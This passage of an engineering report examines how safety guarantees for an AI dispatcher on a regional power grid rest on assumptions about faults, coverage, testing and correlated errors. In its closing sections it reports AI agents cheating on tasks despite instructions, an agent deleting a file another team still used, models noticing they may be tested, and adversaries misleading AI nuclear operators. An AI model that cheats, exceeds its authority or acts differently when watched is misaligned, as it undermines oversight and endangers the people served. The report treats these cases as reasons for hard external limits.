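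Six days earlier, federal regulators had ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026. PJM expects the requirements for staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027. Texas already has its own requirements, in effect since August 2026. According to Savalia, Texan planners are told to assume that a large load whose settings are in doubt disconnects if the voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect during the simulation. If the owner documents better performance, the load gets a more favourable model.

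This default would have predicted the loss in the 2024 event, when the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for at least 42 milliseconds. The predicted loss would have come at the first dip instead of the third, but that error is conservative for a safety study.

### Spare supplies fail independently

Nuclear plants have several backup power supplies because a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden sent a voltage surge into the plant. The reactor had four separate emergency power systems and needed two. The surge knocked out the battery-backed supplies in two of them. Those systems' diesel generators started but could not connect, because their controls drew power from the failed supplies. Staff connected them by hand about twenty minutes later.

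The other two systems worked and kept the reactor cooled. But all four used the same kind of battery-backed supply, so a slightly different surge might have disabled them all. The plant was designed to withstand the loss of any two systems, but it may have had almost no margin against a voltage surge. The owner modified the supplies before restarting the reactor.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, an earthquake cut off the outside grid on 11 March 2011, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant. The owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water disabled twelve of the thirteen diesel generators and much of the power distribution equipment. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The nuclear regulator Japan created in 2012 required plants to prepare for larger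 tsunamis and for the loss of all normal power supplies.

More diesel generators in the same low-lying rooms would not have helped. The fault assumption underestimated the flood, and the spares were no longer independent once the water rose high enough to reach nearly all of them. A rule that only counts failures does not cover the size of the event that causes them, so a safety guarantee also needs a stated limit for the largest flood, storm or voltage surge.

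### How often each kind of assumption failed

The last column of the table lists the kinds of error in each case. "Information" means operators lacked or did not calculate what they needed to know. "Model" covers missing contingencies and wrong settings or sizes. "Independence" means one cause disabled several components. "Count" means more unrelated faults occurred than the rule allowed for.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Loss | Errors |
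|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada, 2003 | Operators know the state of the grid | 61,800 MW of demand | Information, independence, count |
| Western Balkans, 2024 | Operators know the state of the grid | Three countries and part of a fourth, for three hours | Information, independence |
| Continental Europe, 2006 | Someone performs the check | Over 15 million households | Information, model |
| Continental Europe, 2021 | The list contains the element that fails | 233 MW of demand | Model |
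| South Australia, 2016 | Wind farms behave as modelled | The whole state | Model, independence |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Losses stay within 1,000 MW | Over one million consumers | Independence, model |
| Virginia, 2024 | Demand stays connected | 1,500 MW moved to backup power | Independence, model |
| Forsmark, 2006 | Spare supplies fail independently | Two of four emergency power systems | Independence |
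| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Floods stay below the design height | Three reactors | Model, independence |

The assumption that faults are independent failed in seven of the nine cases, the assumption about the model in six, and the assumption about information in three. The assumption about how many faults can occur at once failed only in 2003, when the alarm software, the state estimator and the tree-damaged lines failed on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons. Even that case qualifies only if software faults are included, and the N-1 criterion covers only power equipment.

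Some of these classifications are debatable. The 2019 British case would go under "count" if we accept the operator's description of it as a rare coincidence. The Ohio lines that hit trees could be classed as separate failures because each tree grew on its own, but the same trimming programme had missed all of those trees.

The nine cases cannot show how often N-1 works, because they were selected as failures. Britain's grid withstands more than 1,000 lightning strikes a year without customers losing power. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the grid in northern Ohio still met N-1 after several lines in Indiana, a large generating unit near Cleveland and a line in southern Ohio tripped before 15:05.

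This success also distorts the tally, because where N-1 stops single, unrelated failures from becoming blackouts, most of the remaining blackouts will have shared causes, wrong models or missing information. Relaxing N-1 because the assumed number of failures was so rarely wrong would therefore be a mistake, since ordinary lightning strikes could start causing blackouts if operators stopped preparing for single failures.

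## Estimating how often the assumptions hold

Past blackouts show which assumptions can fail, but not how often they do. In 1992 David Powell, a researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, introduced a measure for this called assumption coverage. Freiling and Armknecht explain in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* that this is the probability that a component, once it has failed, behaves as the designer assumed. If a voltage sensor falls silent in 99 of every 100 failures and sends a wrong value in the other one, the assumption that it fails silently has a coverage of 99 percent.

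### The limit on what a proof can support

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as the loss of a line. Let *X* mean that the assumptions hold on a given demand, and *U* that the outcome is unsafe. An unsafe outcome occurs either with the assumptions true or with them false, so

*P(U) = P(U and X) + P(U and not X)*

The first term is at most the chance of an unsafe outcome when the assumptions hold, and the second is at most the chance that they do not hold. Therefore

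*P(U) ≤ P(U | X) + P(not X)*

A correct proof makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. If the assumptions fail once in 10,000 demands, the proof can't justify claiming a rate of unsafe outcomes lower than one in 10,000 demands.

The true risk may be lower, because assumptions can fail harmlessly. For example, two of the region's three lines might fail on a night when the region imports only 60 MW, which the third line can carry alone. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) includes a separate term for such outcomes in its version of the formula. The company can use them to lower its risk estimate only if it has evidence from outside the proof.

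One assumption for the three-line region is that no second line fails during the 20 minutes the AI needs to readjust the generators. Suppose each line fails once a year, so the AI has to readjust three times a year. If lines fail independently, the chance that one of the other two fails within 20 minutes is 2 × 20 / 525,600, or about 1 in 13,000, and the assumption fails about once in 4,400 years. But if one failure in every hundred also involves a second line, because of a storm or a shared tower, the assumption fails about once in 33 years, and halving the AI's response time would barely change that figure.

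Designers often skip this estimate. Esteves-Veríssimo (2022), in *Assumptions in computer science*, objects that they usually stop work on an algorithm once they have shown that its properties follow from the assumptions. Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004), in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, modelled 12,600 configurations of an aerospace system whose computers use a proven procedure to agree on which of them are working. The proofs relied on the same limit on faults for every configuration, but the probability that this limit would not hold during a one-hour mission ranged from less than one in 100 billion to more than one in a thousand.

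Coverage is harder to estimate for deliberate attacks. Freiling and Armknecht point out that engineers can often measure how frequently components fail, and that protecting a system against those failures does not change the rate. But attackers look for a way around the protection, so an assumption about them can suddenly become false.

### Weaker assumptions need more parts

A designer can raise coverage by assuming less about how units fail. The assumption that a failed unit may do anything holds more often than the assumption that it stops sending output. But if the units have to agree with each other, the system then needs 3*k* + 1 units instead of *k* + 1 to withstand *k* failures, and each extra unit can also fail.

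Powell compares the two choices for units that each fail once in five years on average, over a ten-hour mission. If the designer assumed silent failures and a unit fails in any other way, he counts the whole system as failed. His model gives these results, in failures per billion missions:

| The design withstands | Units | Coverage of "fails silently": 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
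| No failures | 1 | 228,000 | 228,000 | 228,000 |
| One silent failure | 2 | 4,600 | 98 | 53 |
| Two silent failures | 3 | 6,800 | 68 | 0.7 |
| One arbitrary failure | 4 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Two arbitrary failures | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At 99 percent coverage, adding a third unit to the silent-failure design makes it less reliable, because the third unit can also fail in a way the design does not handle. At 99.99 percent, two units assumed to fail silently are more reliable than four that may fail arbitrarily. The two designs are equally reliable at about 99.94 percent. A company choosing between them therefore needs to know whether one failure in a thousand or one in ten thousand is not silent, and few companies have observed enough failures to tell.

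A guarantee can also rest on alternatives. Suppose the gate blocks a command when either the state estimate or a separate set of current sensors shows an overload coming, so that the region is safe if either source is right. If the first is right on 99 percent of demands and the second on 98 percent, the chance that at least one is right is

*0.99 + 0.98 − P(both right)*

If the errors are independent, this comes to 99.98 percent. If the state estimate is wrong only when the sensors are also wrong, the figure is 99 percent, and the second source does not improve it.

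### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Take two protection channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel as well. If *q* is the failure probability of one channel, then

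*P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²*

With *β* at 5 percent, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. The pair fails about once in 20,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Almost all of the remaining risk is in the first term. In the simplest version of the model, a shared cause disables every channel, so adding a third or fourth channel still leaves 50 failures in a million. Making each channel ten times as reliable reduces joint failures only tenfold; if the channels failed independently, it would reduce them a hundredfold. Reducing *β*, for example with separate power supplies or different designs, is often the better investment.

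The model's main weakness is that *β* is hard to estimate. Shared failures are rare in well-designed equipment, so engineers tend to set *β* with a checklist that scores features such as physical separation. Choosing 10 percent instead of 1 percent changes the result about ninefold. *β* is also an average over all causes of failure. It may be close to zero for worn-out parts and close to 100 percent for a flood, so a value estimated from ordinary maintenance records can be far too low for events like floods.

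### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software does not wear out, so identical copies of a program share every bug. In the 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority result. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986.

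Knight and Leveson gave nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. The students worked separately. Each received fifteen worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed from program to program so that they would not filter out the same faults everywhere. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

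Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under one percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected if the programs failed independently at 127. The excess was about a hundred standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

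In the published counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 inputs in a million, and two programs picked at random failed together on an average of 13. If their failures had been independent, the average would have been 0.36. A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of 54, which is useful but far less than the factor of almost 2,000 that independence predicts. In the beta-factor model, these counts correspond to a *β* of about 2 percent.

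Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle at one point was 180 degrees or zero, and others forgot one of the two possibilities. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. Using programs from two universities did not protect against common faults, because programs from different universities shared them.

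One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. For example, suppose one percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one in 1,000 inputs. Even if the programmers make their mistakes separately, two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 1,000,000 expected if the programs' failures were independent.

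The experiment used one small problem, programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. Shape of Code notes that later studies with people found much lower error rates. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than theory predicts, not that the method is useless.

In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using programs written by AI coding agents and varying the agent, the model and the programming language. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68 percent of the possible groups never failed. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs,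 so voting protected them much less than the average suggests.

### Line outages and the size of blackouts

A severe storm makes every power line in its path more likely to fail. In *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data With a Branching Process* (2012), the engineer Ian Dobson used a utility's records to measure how strongly outages depend on one another. He grouped the outages by time, starting a new cascade after a gap of more than an hour and a new generation within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. He then calculated, for each generation, the average number of outages per outage in the previous generation.

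If that average is *m* in every generation, a single outage leads to a total of

*1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)*

outages. With *m* at 0.2 the total is 1.25, and with *m* at 0.9 it is 10. Dobson found that the average rises as a cascade continues. Most first outages lead to nothing further, but after two or three generations another is much more likely. An estimate based on how often single lines fail therefore misses the part of the record that matters most for a guarantee.

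Blackout sizes show a similar pattern. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole, 2004) analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found a heavy tail, meaning that the frequency of blackouts declines slowly with size, roughly as a power of it. Suppose that every blackout is at least 100 MW and that the share exceeding a given size halves whenever that size doubles. One in 20 would then exceed 2,000 MW. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 100 MW, only one in 485 million would.

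The paper attributes the heavy tail to the way a grid drifts towards its limits as demand grows and companies use up spare capacity, until blackouts prompt new investment. Other researchers dispute this explanation, but the heavy tail is in the data whatever its cause. A short record without a large blackout is therefore weak evidence, and one event can multiply the average loss. Coverage alone also does not measure risk, because two guarantees may each fail once in 33 years, one with a loss of 80 MW and the other by starting a cascade through neighbouring regions.

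### How much testing can show

If a system fails on each demand with probability *q*, independently of other demands, the chance that it handles *n* demands without failing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). This chance falls to 5 percent when *nq* is about 3. After *n* demands without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *q* is at most about 3/*n*. To support a claim of at most one failure per 10,000 demands, the tester needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the upper limit on *q* rises to about 4.7/*n*.

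The three-line region has three line losses a year, so observing 30,000 would take 10,000 years. A simulator can produce that many in a day, but the resulting limit applies to the real grid only if the simulator includes the faults that occur there, in the right proportions.

Even large fleets cannot run long enough to demonstrate higher targets. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, say that equipment needs 3 million hours of operation without a failure to count as proven in use at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, and 300 million at the highest. One controller would need about 340 years for the first and 34,000 years for the second. Hours from a hundred controllers could be added together, but only if the controllers are alike and run in similar surroundings, and a software update can make the earlier hours irrelevant.

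For aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a requirement that some failures never occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Regulators usually interpret this as at most one failure in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion hours of testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that redundancy does not remove the need for such long testing. Two channels with modest, measurable failure rates would meet the target if they failed independently. But confirming that they fail together no more than once in a billion hours would take as long as testing the target directly.

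Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose the assessor initially considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *k* demands without a failure, the chance of getting through the next *m* is

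*(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)*

If *m* equals *k*, this is about one half, so a controller that has run for a year without failing has roughly even odds of another failure-free year, unless there is other evidence that it is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a careful design process or a proof can count as such evidence, but doubted that it could justify a figure thousands of times better than the one the tests support.

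These calculations assume that demands are independent, but a grid's demands are not. For example, thirty line losses in one storm all test the same conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) removes the assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that in such studies small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

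### Faults that nobody has thought of

The bound from assumption coverage requires the probability that the assumptions fail. Engineers can estimate the part due to known causes, such as two lines on one tower. Critics object that the rest cannot be estimated, because no database lists a fault that nobody has imagined. Before 2016, for example, no engineer at the market operator could have estimated the probability that the South Australian wind farms would shut down after repeated voltage dips. If the probability of such unforeseen faults is unknown, the total is also unknown, and a coverage of "99.99 percent" accounts only for the causes on the list.

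Conservative Bayesian methods provide a partial answer. They use the record of the whole system, in which a failure counts whatever its cause, so the assessor doesn't need a list of faults. The assessor needs to state only the few initial beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst result consistent with them.

Salako and Muhammad discuss a simple case from earlier work by Strigini and Povyakalo. An assessor is 50 percent confident that a controller has no fault that could make it fail, and has no view on how often it fails otherwise. Before any testing, the worst case is a 50 percent chance that it fails on the first demand. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is a controller that, if faulty, fails about once in 8,000 demands, because one that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test and a much rarer failure would pose less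 risk. The chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is then at most 2.6 percent, however the assessor's initial doubt was spread across possible failure rates.

This caution requires far more testing. An assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also be free of failures. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities this assessor gives to three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher. In the worst case consistent with these, the assessor needs 46,861 demands, about ten times as many. A single failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320 respectively. In the simpler case above, where the assessor's only belief is 50 percent confidence that the controller is faultless, a single failure leaves no assurance at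 all, because it is then possible that the controller almost always fails.

The critics are still partly right. Someone has to justify the initial 50 percent, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such beliefs strongly influence the answer when the reliability target is very high. The method also assumes that future demands resemble past ones. Unforeseen faults that were present all along could have shown up in the record, but not those that arrive later with a new data centre, a different make of inverter or the next version of the AI. After each such change, the company has to show why the old record still applies or start a new one.

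## Deciding what to assume about the AI's own faults

The N-1 guarantee for the three-line region assumes that the AI works. To drop that assumption, the company has to state how the AI might fail, but the categories engineers use for other equipment do not fit a learned controller well.

### Between random faults and design faults

Safety standards divide faults into random and systematic. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the definitions in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Random hardware failures occur unpredictably and follow a probability distribution, so engineers can give them a rate. Systematic failures have a definite cause that only a change in the design, manufacturing process or procedures can remove. For software, the standard covers only systematic failures, so engineers look for bugs and fix them rather than assign the program a failure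 rate.

A controller that has learned from data gets its errors from training, so every copy has them, as with a software bug. A second copy is therefore no use as a backup against an input that misleads the first. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer differently, but they tend to go wrong on the same inputs.) Engineers cannot fix these errors by correcting a line of code, and retraining may remove one error and introduce another. Some errors will remain, and the company can at best estimate how often they occur, as it does with hardware failures.

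Specialists disagree about whether such an estimate means much. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls measuring software safety through random failures "technically infeasible" and argues that it does not help uncover design faults. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) defends numerical targets for learned components. It argues that these components probably contain systematic faults that nobody has removed, and that good methods exist for estimating how often operation will trigger those faults. Those methods work only if operating conditions resemble test conditions.

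The AI's error rate also changes with conditions. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) compares this to hardware that fails more often at some temperatures than at others. Suppose the AI makes one bad decision in 10,000 in ordinary weather and one in 20 in severe storms, which make up one percent of the year. Its average error rate is about 6 in 10,000. But if half of all line losses happen in storms, the chance of a bad decision just after a line loss is 2.5 percent, about 40 times the average. Storms are a common cause of both faults, so the company's list of contingencies should include an AI error together with the loss of a line.

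### Assuming a fixed error rate

The fault model can treat the AI like hardware that fails at a known rate. Braband and Schäbe propose giving the AI a share of the dangerous random failures that a safety standard allows. This leaves the AI with the most authority, because the company accepts a few bad commands instead of guarding against them.

Showing that an AI's error rate is low enough takes a lot of testing. An AI that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. Limiting it to one bad decision in ten years requires an error rate below about one in a million, and demonstrating that rate takes about 3 million independent test decisions without an error, or about 30 years' worth. Braband and Schäbe add that counting errors is not enough, because some matter more than others and a single wrong answer can indicate a whole region of similar inputs that the AI gets wrong.

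Published tests of AI agents on power-system work are far smaller. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) ran each model ten times on one or both of two tasks. The first was to repair the computer model of a solar plant whose control settings made it unstable, by changing four settings in at most five attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine. The second was to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven, and Qwen 7B, a small open model, in none. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

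*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) is broader, covering 41 kinds of compact engineering problem. The two best agents produced workable solutions to 40 of the 41 published problems and to all 41 of a freshly generated set. Scores also depended on the software that connects a model to its task. The open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 with one such program and 0.44 with another, so an error rate measured for a model may not hold after the company changes that software.

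Some recent models reason that they may be in a test, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they will behave in operation.

### Assuming errors only outside the training range

A less demanding claim is that the AI works correctly in conditions like those in its training and may fail elsewhere. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO 21448, another standard for cars, handles this. The designer defines the conditions in which the system should operate, detects when the system has left them, and provides a safe fallback. The company then needs evidence for all three steps and evidence that the AI makes no dangerous errors within the defined conditions.

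That last requirement is hard to meet. Rueß and Burton point out in *Safe AI* (2022) that a neural network can give a wrong answer even for an input from its own training data. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), Mylonas, Foti and colleagues found that an AI agent's performance can differ widely between similar conditions. Their standard test grid has 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible double outages. Each agent could check 80 of these with a power-flow calculation and then had to name the 20 worst. Across eight versions of the grid that differed only in demand and dispatch, GPT-5.5 found an average of 30 percent of the true worst 20, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. A simple rule that starts with the most heavily loaded lines found 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Three smaller language models found between 1 and 8 percent, no better than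 checking pairs at random. None of the four models tried to change the dispatch to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for it.

Newer models may do better, and the test covered only overloads and islanding, not voltage. The test still shows a failure that a company could easily leave out of its fault model. An AI that chooses which contingencies to check can fail by omitting a dangerous one, even if it never issues a wrong command. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for concluding, without supporting calculations, that an unsafe case is secure.

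Detecting when inputs fall outside the range of the training data is also difficult. Suppose the training data include winter evenings with 80 MW of local generation and spring nights with 110 MW of demand, but never the two together. A monitor that checks each value separately will accept both, even though the combination can push the voltage too high. For a language model, nobody outside the developer may know what the training data contained. Checking the inputs also won't catch every error. *PowerBench* (2026) tested frontier models on analyzing equipment data and found that they did reasonably well with one device but struggled with several, and that many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

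The main operational drawback of this assumption is that the AI hands control to staff in unusual conditions, which are often the hardest to manage. The company has to keep enough trained staff on shift to take over in a storm, although they will have had less practice since the AI began doing the routine work.

### Assuming any command within the AI's authority

Under the most cautious fault model, the AI can issue any command that the equipment will accept from it, at any moment and in any order. This resembles the arbitrary class of sensor failures, except that the AI's authority limits the damage. The company needs a complete list of the commands the AI can send, proof that something outside the AI enforces the limits, and simulations of the worst that can happen within those limits, but it needs no evidence about the quality of the AI.

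Authority here has to mean what the AI can technically do, because instructions are a weak limit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under them.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up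 disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases.

None of these rates applies directly to grid dispatch, but the deleted file has a counterpart in a control room. An AI told to cut costs could shut down the generators that the region needs in case a line fails. Such a command would not be random, and a fault model that treats errors as small deviations from the right answer would not include it.

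An attacker may also choose which errors the AI makes. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put teams of five AI operators in charge of a simulated nuclear control room while adversaries sent them misleading messages. With each of four frontier models, roughly one session in ten ended with the plant losing a critical safety function. Fixed rules in the simulator, not the AI operators, determined how much authority each action required.

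### AI contingencies for the three-line region

The company can now add the AI to its list of contingencies. In the table, the first two cases begin early in the evening, when the region uses 220 MW and generates 40 MW of it. The others begin at the peak, when it uses 260 MW and generates 80 MW. The region imports 180 MW at both times, and it can withstand the loss of a line as long as imports are at or below 200 MW.

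| Contingency | What happens |
|---|---|
| The AI stops | Local generation stays at 40 MW. If demand rises by 1 MW a minute, imports pass 200 MW after 20 minutes and reach 220 MW at the peak. |
| The AI freezes on old data | It continues to calculate with a demand of 220 MW and lowers local generation to 20 MW to save money. At the peak, imports reach 240 MW. |
| The AI issues the worst single command | It shuts down all local generation. If output falls by 4 MW a minute, imports pass 200 MW after 5 minutes and reach 260 MW after 20. |
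| The AI issues a plausible sequence of bad commands | It lowers local generation by 5 MW every quarter of an hour. Imports reach 200 MW after an hour and 220 MW after two. |
| The AI errs in several control rooms | If 38 similar regions each disconnect 80 MW at once, the total is 3,040 MW, more than continental Europe's fastest reserves must cover. |

None of the first four AI faults blacks out the region by itself. Even at 260 MW of imports, each line carries only 87 MW. But at that level the next line loss would start a cascade, which is another reason to simulate each AI fault together with the loss of a line.

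A frozen AI is harder to notice than one that has stopped, because its commands keep arriving. The maximum age for measurements therefore has to apply to the data behind each command as well.

Limiting the size of each command does not stop a sequence of commands that each look plausible but together cause harm. A company that allowed changes of up to 10 MW would accept every step of a sequence made up of smaller changes. It could not find all such sequences by simulation either, because an AI that can choose among ten commands at each step has a trillion possible sequences of twelve steps.

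Limiting the resulting state avoids the search. Suppose the generators' own control equipment keeps their total output at or above 60 MW, whatever the AI sends. With demand at or below 260 MW, imports cannot exceed 200 MW. As long as the generators themselves work, the lines can withstand the loss of any one line after any sequence of generation commands, including none at all. After a line loss, local generation still has to rise to 160 MW. If the AI is faulty at that moment, someone else has to raise generation before a second line fails.

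Voltage needs its own limits. On a mild spring night, the worst command may be to switch off the reactors, and the 60 MW floor makes the effect worse by reducing the load on the lines.

### Control rooms that share a model

When several control rooms use the same model, the company should assume that they can all err at once, because the same heatwave or software update can reach them all within hours. In Kopetz's terms, the control rooms form a single fault-containment region. Buying different models might help, but the evidence is mixed.

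*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. These figures measure how similar the errors are, not how often two models err together.

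Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured joint failures directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

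The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that suppliers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead used a compression program to estimate how similarly 38 models write, and found that models with similar writing more often shared wrong answers on unrelated questions. Five-model groups chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups of equal ability. This modest gain was measured on exam-style questions, not control work.

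AI models have also made shared errors in power-system benchmarks. In Trashchenkov's tests, all three agents failed one battery-scheduling problem in the same way. Zhang and colleagues asked models to estimate the effects of a short circuit before simulating it. In one case the lowest voltage was 65.5 percent of nominal, and the typical estimates of all five models that completed the task were too optimistic, ranging from 68 to 72 percent. The models had all consulted the same library of past simulations, which may be why they erred in the same direction. Control rooms that use different AI models can likewise make the same mistake if they share a forecast or a grid model.

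Test software can also share faults. Trashchenkov's program for checking answers contained an error about where a fault indicator registers current. The benchmark's reference solutions used the same code, so the program and the solutions agreed. Trashchenkov discovered the error only because all three agents gave the same correct answer and the program rejected it.

*NRT-Bench* provides the main evidence that different models fail roughly independently. Adversaries defeated at least one of the four models in about a third of the 149 sessions, and never defeated all four in the same session. If each model failed independently in a tenth of sessions, at least one would fail in 34 percent of them, so the result is close to independence. But the adversaries' messages were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to each control room's model might defeat more of them. The experiment also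 tested deliberate deception, whereas a rare weather pattern may mislead every model trained on too few examples of it.

For the region's guarantee, it would be reasonable to assume that different models fail independently only to the extent supported by tests of how often they fail together on the same dispatch problems. Until those tests are done, installing updates in one control room at a time is an easy precaution.

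### How much authority the cautious assumption leaves

The strongest reason to assume arbitrary commands is that very little evidence supports the other two fault models. The assumption also remains valid when the developer updates the AI. A measured error rate may then be out of date, but a 60 MW floor works the same way whichever model sends the commands.

Critics of this approach reply that an AI restricted enough to be harmless would be of little use. An AI could have switched Spain's shunt reactors in time in April 2025, but one with authority over every reactor could also cause an overvoltage in seconds. Similarly, if an AI is able to disconnect 80 MW of customers at any time so that it can save the region's last line, the company has to accept that it might disconnect them when there is no emergency.

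Limits also cost money. On a night when the region uses 150 MW, it could safely import all of that power, but the floor requires it to generate 60 MW locally. If local power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour than imported power, the floor adds €3,000 an hour, or almost €9 million a year if this happens eight hours a day.

The objection is weaker where the company can set separate limits for each kind of command. It can let the AI raise generation freely within the voltage limits but not lower it below the floor, or let it switch reactors only one at a time, with a pause between switches. It can also wire the equipment that disconnects customers to respond to the AI only while a sensor on the last line shows an overload. A faulty AI could then still fail to disconnect customers when it should, but it could not disconnect them when the sensor shows no overload.

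Simple limits like these will not be enough for every task. A floor that follows demand would save most of the €9 million, but a system would have to calculate it from live measurements, and a fault in that system could remove the protection. On a national grid, where the safe output of one power station depends on hundreds of others, few useful commands are harmless in every state. The critics are right that the assumption leaves an AI on such a grid with little authority of its own, and most of its commands would need approval from a person or a gate.

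The company can still use an estimated error rate for financial decisions. It might assume that the AI could issue any command when it promises that nobody loses supply, and use the measured rate to predict how much fuel the AI's mistakes will waste. If the true rate is ten times higher, the company loses money, but its promise to customers does not depend on that rate.

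## What the safety check around the AI itself assumes

When a gate has to approve the AI's commands, the guarantee depends on the gate instead of the AI. A gate is simpler than the AI and easier to verify, but it has its own fault assumption, and some faults can cause both the AI and the gate to make wrong decisions.

### How a simple check can control a complex program

Engineers had a standard design for this problem long before language models. The simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a simple, verified controller with a complex one that performs well but that nobody can verify. A decision module chooses which of the two controls the equipment.

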